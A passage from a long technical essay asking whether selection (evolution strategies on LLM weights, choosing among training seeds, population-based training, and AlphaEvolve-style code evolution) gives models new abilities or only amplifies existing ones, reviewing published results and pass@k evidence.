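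Real variants may be nothing like this. Noise small enough to leave a model working may push it towards the same few answers for every letter, in which case no choice of voters would reproduce the table. An output bias is even more limited in this way, because it favours the same tokens for every question. Running both methods on an arbitrary table, with the vote included, would therefore be a better test of whether weight noise can supply something new than running them on more mathematics problems.

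## Does repeated selection on weights go beyond what the base model could reach?

One round of random changes to a trained model's weights seems mostly to bring out what the model could already do. The argument for cumulative selection depends on many rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Evolution strategies (ES) are the main way to apply this to a language model's weights, and since 2025 several groups have run ES for hundreds of rounds on models with billions of weights. ES works about as well as reinforcement learning, but it does not work by finding an outstanding variant and copying it.

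### From one offspring to a weighted average

Ingo Rechenberg's original method, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one altered offspring and kept the better of the two. Instead of keeping one variant, later versions move the parent by (α/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ, which is the step size α times the score-weighted average of the noise εₙ in all N variants. In the version now used on language models, Zₙ is the number of standard deviations by which a variant's score exceeds the population average. Z is negative for variants that score below average, so the formula subtracts their noise, and they affect the next parent as much as the above-average variants do.

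In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that evolution strategies (ES) could train networks to play Atari games about as well as reinforcement learning. Over the next few years, researchers used populations of 10,000 or more variants on networks with at most a few million weights. Larger networks seemed likely to need even more variants, which would have made ES impractical for language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that 30 variants were enough for models with up to eight billion weights. Each variant always chooses the most probable next token, so differences in score come from the weights and not from lucky sampling. To save memory, the program stores only the seed of each variant's noise and regenerates the noise when needed.

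On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, evolution strategies (ES) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. The smallest model improved from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but never passed 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

That lead over reinforcement learning has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same ES code with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on two models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, their ES result (15.2%) was close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported, but their GRPO result was 37.6%, compared with 14.5% in the earlier paper. The earlier paper may have used a poorly tuned GRPO baseline. However, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026),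 in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that 300 rounds of ES slightly beat GRPO on all four of their tasks. The two methods are probably about equal in single-attempt accuracy.

### A parent that improves while all its variants are worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, scored the parent as well as its variants in an otherwise ordinary ES run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles and, in a separate run, on Countdown. Each run lasted 500 rounds. Each round had 30 variants, which all answered the same 800 problems.

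At the start, a good share of the variants beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero and stayed there, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with an image classifier of only 60,000 weights that started from random values. If ES worked by promoting the best variant, these runs should have stalled, because every variant was worse than the parent it would have replaced.

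Their explanation has three parts, beginning with the size of the noise. They took saved copies of the parent from different points in training and made 300 variants of each at several noise sizes. Around the base model, more noise spread the scores out but left their average about the same. By round 100, more noise clearly lowered the average. By round 500, Sudoku variants with the usual amount of noise scored several standard deviations below the parent. Training had brought the parent to a point where a large change to its weights in almost any direction made it worse.

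The ranking of the variants remains informative even when all of them are worse than the parent. Noise that did relatively well at the large size also tended to do relatively well at a small size, where some variants beat the parent. This is possible because random vectors with billions of entries all have almost exactly the same magnitude, so every variant loses about the same amount from taking a large step. The remaining differences between variants partly reflect which directions are better.

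Dailey and colleagues tried using less noise so that some variants would beat the parent, but the parent learned much less. Tiny changes to the weights make the score change erratically, and with very little noise these erratic changes hide the real differences between directions.

To measure how much the last part, the averaging, contributes, they ran another 500 rounds in which the parent moved only toward the best of the 30 variants, by a step as long as a normal ES update. The parent still improved, even when the best variant was worse than the parent, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

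### How 30 noisy directions add up

Geometry shows why the average does better. At any point in training, a small change to the weights raises the score fastest in one particular direction. Each variant's noise has a part u along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it. u is drawn from a standard normal distribution, while the remainder has a length of about √d, where d is the number of weights.

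Suppose for now that the score depends only on u, so that Z equals u. Each variant then moves the parent αu²/N in the useful direction. Since u² averages 1, all N variants together move it by α. The remainders point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, and so

signal = α  and  noise = α√((d − 1)/N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 variants, the noise is about 15,000 times the signal (√(7,000,000,000/30)). With one variant, it would be about 84,000 times. Adding variants reduces the noise without changing the signal. Erratic scores weaken the signal without reducing the noise, so the real ratio is probably higher than 15,000.

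If nearly all the movement is random, the weights' distance from their starting point after T rounds should be about α√(dT/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants. For the four-billion-weight model that Hoy and colleagues trained with α = 0.00075 and 30 variants, the formula gives 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

The parent can improve despite this sideways movement because most directions hardly affect its score and each update is short. With the settings used by Dailey and colleagues (noise size σ = 0.001 and step size α = 0.0005), an update is about one eleventh as long as the noise that made each variant. In their model, the harm from a random step grows with the square of its length, so the update does about 1/120 as much harm as the average variant suffers, which is little enough for the signal to outweigh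 it.

The same model explains the best-of-30 result. The best of 30 draws from a bell curve has a u of about 2.04. When its noise is shrunk to the length of an ES update, it moves the parent 2.04α/√30, or about 0.37α, in the useful direction. The weighted average moves the parent the full α, so the average should make about 2.7 times as much progress with a step of the same length.

ES therefore works by averaging many weak signals, and a run can succeed without ever producing a rare exceptional variant. If one does appear, averaging dilutes its influence. When the other 29 variants all get the same score, the exceptional one's Z cannot exceed √29, or about 5.4, however well it does. With the settings above, the next parent would move only about 9% of the way towards it.

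Dailey and colleagues describe this as a new kind of optimisation, different from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods. But its resemblance to gradient descent matters more for the question of sudden abilities. Both can go a long way through gradual improvement, but neither is good at crossing a gap that only one variant in many crosses. A parent trained with ES might still show a jump on a pass/fail test, but the jump would come from gradual changes rather than from a single lucky variant.

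### What the base model can do with more attempts

The gains on Countdown compare one attempt before training with one attempt afterwards. They look large enough to suggest a new ability, but the base models might also have solved more problems if given more attempts. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three of the same base models 32 attempts at each Countdown problem. The last column of the table shows their results, beside the single-attempt results from Qiu and colleagues.

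| Model | Base model, 1 attempt | After ES, 1 attempt | Base model, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.7% | 37.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.2% | 51.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 66.8% | 74.8% |

Each untrained model solved more problems in 32 attempts than its ES-trained version solved in one, so amplification could account for all of the gains from training. This comparison is rough because the two groups' test conditions differed and some of the successes in 32 attempts may be guesses.

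Researchers had already been debating the same pattern in reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did with the same number of attempts.

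Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. The result also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but loses some of the rare ones. Distillation, which trains a model on worked answers from a stronger model, did extend what the model could solve.

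Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports the same pattern on a much smaller test. Training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. But the test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, which is a little more informative. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that a different recipe might do better.

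### A few decisions, or about 250

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in a model's answers the gain from RL arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's preferred next token whenever it differed from the base model's.

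Taking only about 4% of the tokens from the trained model recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% on its own. When the researchers instead used the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy rose only to 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. So most of the later benefit came from which tokens the trained model chose, not just from always choosing the most likely token.

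This fits the amplification view, since the base model wrote 96% of each answer and evidently had most of the necessary skills. Verma found a similar concentration in Qwen3-14B, where half of the total change in token probabilities fell on 5% of the tokens, mostly ones the base model had been unsure about.

But changing a small share of the tokens can still have a large effect. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per answer. Many of them probably don't matter. If even 20 were essential, and the base model made each one correctly half the time, it would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Changing a few choices could therefore produce a solution that nobody would have found by sampling the base model. Zhang and colleagues show where the gain is, but not how rarely the base model would have made the same choices.

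The hybrid also had better coverage than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, compared with 61.4%. Training had apparently reduced the variety of the model's answers more than was necessary for the gain in accuracy.

### Why a problem with no successes teaches nothing

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, typically 8, and gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The weight of each answer in the update is

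A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 8 answers are wrong, every r is 0 and so is the average. Every A is then 0, and the problem has no effect on the model.

Groups in which every attempt fails are most common on the problems that would teach the model something new. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time. The model would need about 125 groups, on average, to learn from that problem once.

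ES has much the same weakness. A problem that all 30 variants fail adds zero to every score, so it cannot affect their ranking. But the variants are different models, which gives ES one advantage. Ba and colleagues prove that one attempt from each of several models is at least as likely to include a success as the same number of attempts from one model with the same average success rate. For example, if two variants succeed 0% and 50% of the time, one attempt from each has a 50% chance of including a success, while two attempts from a model that succeeds 25% of the time have a 44% chance. The proof doesn't guarantee an advantage over the parent, whose success rate may be higher than the variants' average.

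Partial credit is one way around the problem, as in the experiment with an invented programming syntax. Another is a curriculum, which concentrates training on problems that the model sometimes solves. As the model improves, it starts to occasionally solve some problems that used to be out of reach. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds something similar into ES. It uses the share of variants that solve each problem to estimate how hard the problem currently is, and adjusts the problem's weight in the score accordingly.

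Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the most striking claim for a curriculum in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They picked 20 problems near that boundary, trained the model on worked solutions from a teacher model, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did all this three times. Average pass@256 on competition and other mathematics problems rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts.

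The use of a teacher weakens this as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, since distillation can do that without reinforcement learning. The base models' scores were also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 competition problems on its first attempt and only 23.3% within 256 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues got 20% on a single attempt when they tested the base version of that model on the same competition. A short limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain the gap, and in that case some of the 226 newly solved problems were already within the base models' abilities. The paper also lists 86 unsolved problems for one model, although the reported pass@256 scores imply about 53.

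### Coverage under evolution strategies

The ES results are more interesting because they didn't involve a teacher. Hayes and colleagues used ES to train models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and sampled them up to 128 times per problem. The trained models solved more problems than their base models at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning usually did better than ES on a single attempt, but ES was typically ahead after two.

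For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also counted the problems that a trained model solved and the base model did not, and the reverse.

| Test | Gained with ES | Lost with ES | Gained with reinforcement learning | Lost with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

On OlympiadBench, ES gained 56 problems and lost 15. Some problems would change columns by luck even if the model were unchanged, but luck should produce about as many losses as gains, so ES did make some hard problems easier for the model. Hayes and colleagues suggest that ES keeps a wider range of solutions because it favours weights that still work well after random changes. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of particular answers.

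We can't tell from these counts whether the 84 gained problems required a new ability. A base model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If ES raises its success rate to 2%, that chance rises to 92%. Across many such problems, coverage would rise a great deal even though the model was only succeeding more often at problems it could already solve. A new ability would produce the same kind of rise.

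Sampling another 3,000 answers to each of the 84 problems, about 250,000 in total, would reveal most of those the base model can solve more than 0.1% of the time. A whole family of similar problems that the base model never solves would be a better test.

Hayes and colleagues work at Cognizant AI Lab, where Qiu and colleagues developed the method, so outside replication matters. Ba and colleagues, a separate group, provide a partial replication. They trained three models on GSM8K with ES and tested each on six tasks. ES raised average pass@32 from 80.2% to 80.9% for the first model, from 78.6% to 80.4% for the second, and from 83.0% to 83.1% for the third. GRPO lowered it for all three. In a harder setting, with a fourth model and competition mathematics, ES raised it from 77.4% to 78.9%.

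The gains over the base models are small, and on several individual tasks the ES-trained models fell slightly below them. The second model's largest gain, from 90.4% to 95.5%, was on a multiple-choice science test with four options. Random guessing would almost certainly find the right option at least once in 32 attempts, so a gain there mainly means more varied answers. The gains on Countdown are better evidence. All three models improved by between 1.9 and 4.0 points on it, although their training had included no Countdown problems. The replication supports the claim that ES preserves coverage better than GRPO does, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that ES extends coverage.

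### What the random movement does to other abilities

An ES update has almost the same length in every round. Even when the variants' scores differ only by chance, the Z values have the same spread, and the parent moves just as far. After a model has learned its task, further rounds therefore bring little benefit but keep adding random changes to the weights, which may harm abilities that the score doesn't measure.

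Abdi and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds of ES, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations for short passages, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed steady with GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained a different model on four tasks in turn. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose slightly with GRPO, but its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. When they used 300 rounds per task instead of 100, the model also lost much of what it had learned on the earlier tasks.

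Ba and colleagues argue that moving the weights a long way doesn't necessarily cause forgetting. Their ES models ended more than 40 times as far from the starting weights as their GRPO models, yet average pass@32 on the five tasks outside training rose in all three. They could also undo the smaller weight changes, which made up most of the total number, with little loss on the trained task. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its training set of only 200 examples. That may be right, but pass@32 can miss forgetting because it requires only one correct answer in 32 attempts. On single attempts, their largest model got slightly worse on four of the five tasks.

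For gradient-based training, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the more a model's outputs on the new task differ from the base model's, the more it forgets. This relationship may be less reliable for ES. Hoy and colleagues found that training on Countdown changed the model's Countdown outputs less with ES than with GRPO. But training on mathematics changed its chemistry outputs far more with ES (KL divergence of 0.62 against 0.01). These effects varied a lot in size between repeated runs.

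Random movement could also help, as neutral mutations do in evolving populations, and ES makes very many nearly neutral changes. So far there is little sign of this. Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of an ES-trained model with those of its GRPO-trained counterpart in several proportions. The two sets of changes were almost at right angles, and the ES model had moved about 90 times as far, but accuracy didn't drop much in any of the mixtures. After a few hundred rounds, the ES model had apparently moved a long way without reaching a different kind of solution. Much longer runs might reach one, but they would also give the random movement more time to damage abilities that the score doesn't measure.

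## Do some training runs acquire an ability that others miss?

Evolution strategies average their variants, so a single outstanding one has little influence. A developer who completes many training runs and keeps the best model, without averaging it with the others, could benefit fully from an outstanding run, if such runs exist. Most published results can't show whether they do, because researchers usually train only one model of each size.

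Runs of the same training recipe differ by chance, because a number called the random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Choosing the best run can produce a jump in capability if some seeds lead to an ability and others don't, but it can't achieve much if every seed gives nearly the same model.

### One recipe, two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on addition and counting, using hundreds of random seeds. For addition, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. For counting, 250 models of each size learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and were then tested on sequences of 60. A model can do well at the lengths it trained on without learning a procedure that works for longer ones.

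At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer problems and one that mostly failed. For addition, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size. But someone who trained one model per size could see failure across a range of sizes and then a sudden jump, because one model fell in the lower group and the next in the upper group. With other seeds, performance across the same sizes rose in a nearly straight line.

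All-or-nothing scoring could have made a smooth range of abilities look like two separate groups, a concern also raised in the dispute over emergence. To check, Zhao and colleagues measured the model's largest error on any token in each answer, then averaged these errors over all the answers. This average changes smoothly as a model improves, yet the addition runs still formed two groups.

Such a split can arise when the training examples fit two rules, as in an experiment where models learned to turn statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a correct question, but the first turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Of 80 six-layer models, most scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different questions,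 while some scored 0%. Three-layer models scored around 70%, apparently without learning either rule properly.

To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random ones. They did this 80 times for each of several training mixes, then trained the models further on those mixes, which combined news text with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most models scored near zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every model scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the right answers.

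The MMLU result is weaker evidence about new abilities than the other two. The upper group had mainly learned to answer in the required format, which the original model could do before the researchers removed part of it. The addition, counting and grammar models started from scratch, but they were tiny. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be too expensive, so nobody knows how often some runs of a full-sized model acquire an ability that others miss.

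### How many runs a rare success takes

If each run independently has probability p of acquiring an ability, the chance that at least one of N runs acquires it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for pass@k.

| Share of runs that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | over 99% | 11 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

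If a slight increase in model size raises the share of training runs that acquire an ability from 1% to 5%, the average score barely changes, but the chance that at least one of 20 runs acquires it rises from 18% to 64%.

Below a certain size, more runs don't seem to help. In the counting task, all 250 one-layer models trained at each width failed on the longer sequences. With two layers, about three quarters of the models of one width succeeded, so two runs would have about a 94% chance of including a success. The one-layer results at any single width are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, but the same failure at every width makes a real limit more likely. For addition, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers.

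A larger model can need more training runs to get one success. Over part of the range of widths, wider counting models succeeded less often than narrower ones, although the successful runs kept getting better as width increased.

The developer also needs a test that can distinguish the runs. In the grammar experiment, models that learned the wrong rule would still score almost 100% on sentences like those in their training data. In the MMLU experiment, the distribution of the models' training errors had one smooth peak, but the distribution of their MMLU scores had two. A developer who chose the run with the lowest training error could easily have missed the ability.

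### Does the leap belong to selection?

As in PBT, ordinary gradient training built the ability in every successful run, and that run would have succeeded even if the developer had trained no others. So the amplification view is right that selection did not create the ability. But selection can still produce a sudden gain. If 5% of runs succeed, picking the best of 20 instead of one at random raises the developer's chance of getting the ability from 5% to 64%.

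The gain can also accumulate, because copies of the selected model inherit its weights. Suppose a developer wants three abilities, each of which appears in 5% of runs that already have the previous one. Without selection, about 1 in 8,000 models trained through all three stages would acquire all three abilities. If the developer instead makes 59 runs at each stage and starts the next stage from a successful one, the chance of producing a model with all three is about 86% after 177 runs. This assumes that later training doesn't destroy the earlier abilities and that the developer can recognise each success.

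But repeating a run 59 times is expensive. The developer might instead train one much larger model for the same money, and larger models usually succeeded more often in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Selecting among complete runs therefore seems most useful when each run is cheap or the developer can't make the model any larger.

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports large differences between fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, especially on small datasets. The best run scored well above the expected score of a single run, and on some datasets its score was competitive with those of newer models that had better pretraining. But the best run was chosen and scored on the same questions, so the winner's curse probably accounts for some of its lead.

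### What repeated pretraining runs show

Studies of larger models have found much less variation between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent, and only two of the 50 runs stood out. Both had sudden spikes in their training error, so these outliers look more like training problems than new abilities.

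But their test for unusual runs could miss an ability that several runs shared, because they looked for scores more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs. If three runs had an ability and seven didn't, and the scores within each group were identical, those three would be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average. A large gap between the groups should still have produced a wide spread of scores, and they generally didn't find one.

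Similar overall scores can also hide different behaviour. On individual multiple-choice questions, the final models agreed only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a three-billion-parameter model trained from three different seeds. Scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones did not.

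These results suggest that choosing among large pretraining runs will usually bring small gains. They can't rule out rare successes, because if an ability appears in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is only 14% with three runs and 40% with ten. Two-humped outcomes may also occur only for abilities that a model is barely large enough to learn, and an average over many tests could easily hide such an ability.

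### Copying the better runs during training

Population-based training (PBT) selects among runs while they are still training. Jaderberg and colleagues trained populations of 10 to 80 game-playing networks, and each network trained for one to ten million steps of play between comparisons. In one version, they ranked the networks by average reward over their last ten games. Each network in the bottom 20% received the weights and settings of a random network from the top 20%. The researchers then multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continued.

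Population based training (PBT) produced higher scores than random search, which trained the same number of networks separately with different settings. PBT raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional games, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On six small StarCraft II tasks, it raised the average from 36% to 39%.

The gains depended on copying both weights and settings. On four of the three-dimensional games, full PBT beat random search every time, copying only the weights beat it on two, and copying only the settings beat it on one. Copying weights spreads the benefits of lucky exploration, while copying settings lets the population change its learning rate (the size of each training step) during training.

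### The record in games

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used PBT to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. A pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. After twelve hours of practice, a pair of professional game testers won only 25% of their games against the agents.

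In this experiment, selection influenced what the agents learned as well as which agents survived. The game awards points for events such as picking up a flag, and each agent had its own table of rewards for these events. Gradient training taught each agent to maximise its own rewards. PBT compared agents by how often they won, copied the better ones, and altered the copies' reward tables and settings.

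Agents that trained against themselves with only wins and losses as rewards learned nothing. With rewards designed by hand, the best such agent levelled off below strong human players. The 30 agents performed well above that level, but they also had a better memory system and a varied set of teammates and opponents, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

Researchers often cite AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, as another success for PBT. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. But it first learned by imitating human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that the first version, before it had played against other agents, already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of agents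 that kept developing new strategies and counters to them.

A league like this keeps changing the problem each agent has to solve, much as parasites did for their hosts in the Avida experiments. That can lead to new abilities even if nobody copies the best agent. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence for combining imitation, self-play and gradient training in a population, but we can learn little from it about what selection adds.

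### When copying removes too much variety

Copying can quickly eliminate most of a population's original runs. Suppose a population has 32 members, and each round replaces the lowest eight with copies of the highest eight. If one member and its descendants always score highest, they will number 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32, so the other 31 runs will be gone after six rounds. In each PBT experiment that Jaderberg and colleagues traced, all the final networks descended from a single starting network, although some other lines had survived for a long time. Populations of ten or fewer sometimes got stuck.

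Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, compared population-based training (PBT) with random search over shorter and longer runs. They trained 32 agents to control each of five simulated robots. After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of or about level with random search on four of the five. After a billion steps, it was behind on four. On a two-legged walker, PBT's score rose only from 3,822 to 3,870 between those points, while random search's rose from 3,309 to 7,005.

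One cause was the learning rate. Lowering it often improves the score immediately, so PBT copies the agents with lower rates. But a lower rate also means smaller training steps, which make it harder for an agent to leave a mediocre strategy, such as running on one leg. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), by two of PBT's inventors, describes the same problem and notes that good hand-designed schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training.

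Doulazmi and colleagues then gave every agent the same fixed settings and copied only weights between agents. PBT improved some results by spreading the weights from lucky runs, but in other cases it still did worse than training agents separately. Loss of variety can therefore worsen results even when the settings are not the cause.

When only some runs acquire an ability, the effect of copying depends on when the outcome is determined. Suppose each of 20 runs has a 5% chance of acquiring an ability late in training, which gives a 64% chance that at least one does. If the starting weights determine which runs succeed, and only one run's descendants remain by then, that 64% falls to about 5%. If later random events determine it, the 20 copies still have separate chances, and copying can spread the first success to all of them.

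Events after the starting weights are set do seem to matter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that changing only the order of the training data produced almost as much variation in a 300-million-parameter model's error as changing both the order and the starting weights. But this was overall error, and differences in a particular ability could arise at a different point in training.

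Developers can slow the loss of variety. *IMPALA* (2018) allowed no copying for the first 20 million frames because early copying reduced diversity. Doulazmi and colleagues divided their 32 agents into four groups that copied at different intervals, the slowest only once every 50 million steps. Agents from the slower groups could replace agents in the faster groups that were stuck. After a billion steps, this method outscored ordinary PBT and random search on all five robots, with a score of 9,545 on the two-legged walker.

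### Population-based training for language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, applied PBT to reinforcement learning on language models with four and nine billion parameters. They compared populations of eight learners with eight learners trained separately from the same starting model, using the same processors and training time.

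The copying rule was stricter than in earlier versions of PBT, to protect variety. It applied only to learners in the bottom quarter. A learner moderately behind the best one had its settings altered, and a learner far behind also copied a stronger learner's weights. The comparisons used scores from the same amount of computing time, so no learner gained an advantage by using more.

The experiments used four benchmarks: logic puzzles (Enigmata), a mixture of science, mathematics, programming and formatting tasks (Nemotron), personal-assistant tasks (Gaia2), and tasks that require writing code to operate apps (AppWorld). PBT gave a higher average score on all four. The table shows test scores in per cent over the last fifth of training for three of these benchmarks, using the four-billion-parameter model. The "chosen learner" is the one that scored best on a separate set of validation questions.

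| Test | Separate learners, average | PBT, average | Separate learners, chosen learner | PBT, chosen learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The last two columns matter most to a developer who will release one model, and PBT's advantage is less consistent there. It almost disappears on Enigmata and reverses on the harder AppWorld tasks. Much of the improvement in the averages came from improving the results of weak learners.

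A simpler method did nearly as well as PBT on Nemotron. Xu and colleagues gave eight learners the same varied starting settings as the PBT population, then trained them separately. The chosen learner scored 60.0%, while PBT scored 62.0% in its first run and 60.1% in a repeat with a different seed. On AppWorld, the simpler method did much worse than PBT, scoring 72.8% on the normal tasks and 51.1% on the harder ones.

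PBT helped most when the starting settings were bad. Xu and colleagues repeated the Enigmata experiment with settings that made training unstable, including a learning rate that was too high. The separate learners improved at first, then got much worse, averaging 40.9% at the end. Copying without changing settings gave 70.1%, and full PBT gave 76.4%, close to its result with good settings. A failing learner could copy a stronger one, including an earlier saved version, so some of this gain came from preserving abilities that training would otherwise have destroyed.

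With good settings, copying alone did as well as full PBT on Enigmata (77.7% and 77.6%). On Nemotron, changing the settings without copying averaged 52.2%, compared with 60.6% for full PBT. Xu and colleagues also combined the final PBT settings into one fixed set and trained eight new learners with it. These learners did better than the original separate learners but worse than PBT, so finding better settings can't explain the whole gain.

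Doubling the population from eight to 16 learners raised the highest Enigmata test score from 79.4% to 81.0%. This is weak evidence that larger populations help, because there was only one run of each size. The two Nemotron runs with eight learners differed by 2.0 points in the chosen learner's score, which is more than this 1.6-point gain. The larger population also used twice as much computation and had more chances to record a high score by luck.

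The results look more like steady improvement and recovery from failure than sudden new abilities. On Enigmata, accuracy in the larger population tended to rise as the models' choices of tokens became less random, which is what amplification would produce. The plotted curves are smoothed averages over eight learners, so they could hide a sudden jump in one learner's score. A learner's score can also jump when the learner copies a better learner's weights, but the better learner already had the ability. Xu and colleagues scored only one or two attempts per task, so the original models might have solved the same tasks with more attempts.

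## When variants are programs around a fixed model, does progress come in leaps?

Selection doesn't have to involve training. In code evolution, the language model stays the same throughout, so any improvement must accumulate in the programs it rewrites. In principle, this makes the amplification view easy to test. The same model can write programs from scratch with the same budget, and the best of these can be compared with the evolved program.

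### How AlphaEvolve searches

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. One problem it was applied to is fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program outputs the circles' positions and radii. The evaluator, a separate program that the user normally supplies, checks that no circles overlap or extend outside the square and then adds up the radii. The previous best sum was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586.

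*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which the system keeps a population of programs, starting from one that the user provides. In each round, the system puts some of the better programs in a prompt, and a language model writes modified versions. The evaluator runs and scores these. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with high scores enter the database from which the system picks programs for later prompts.

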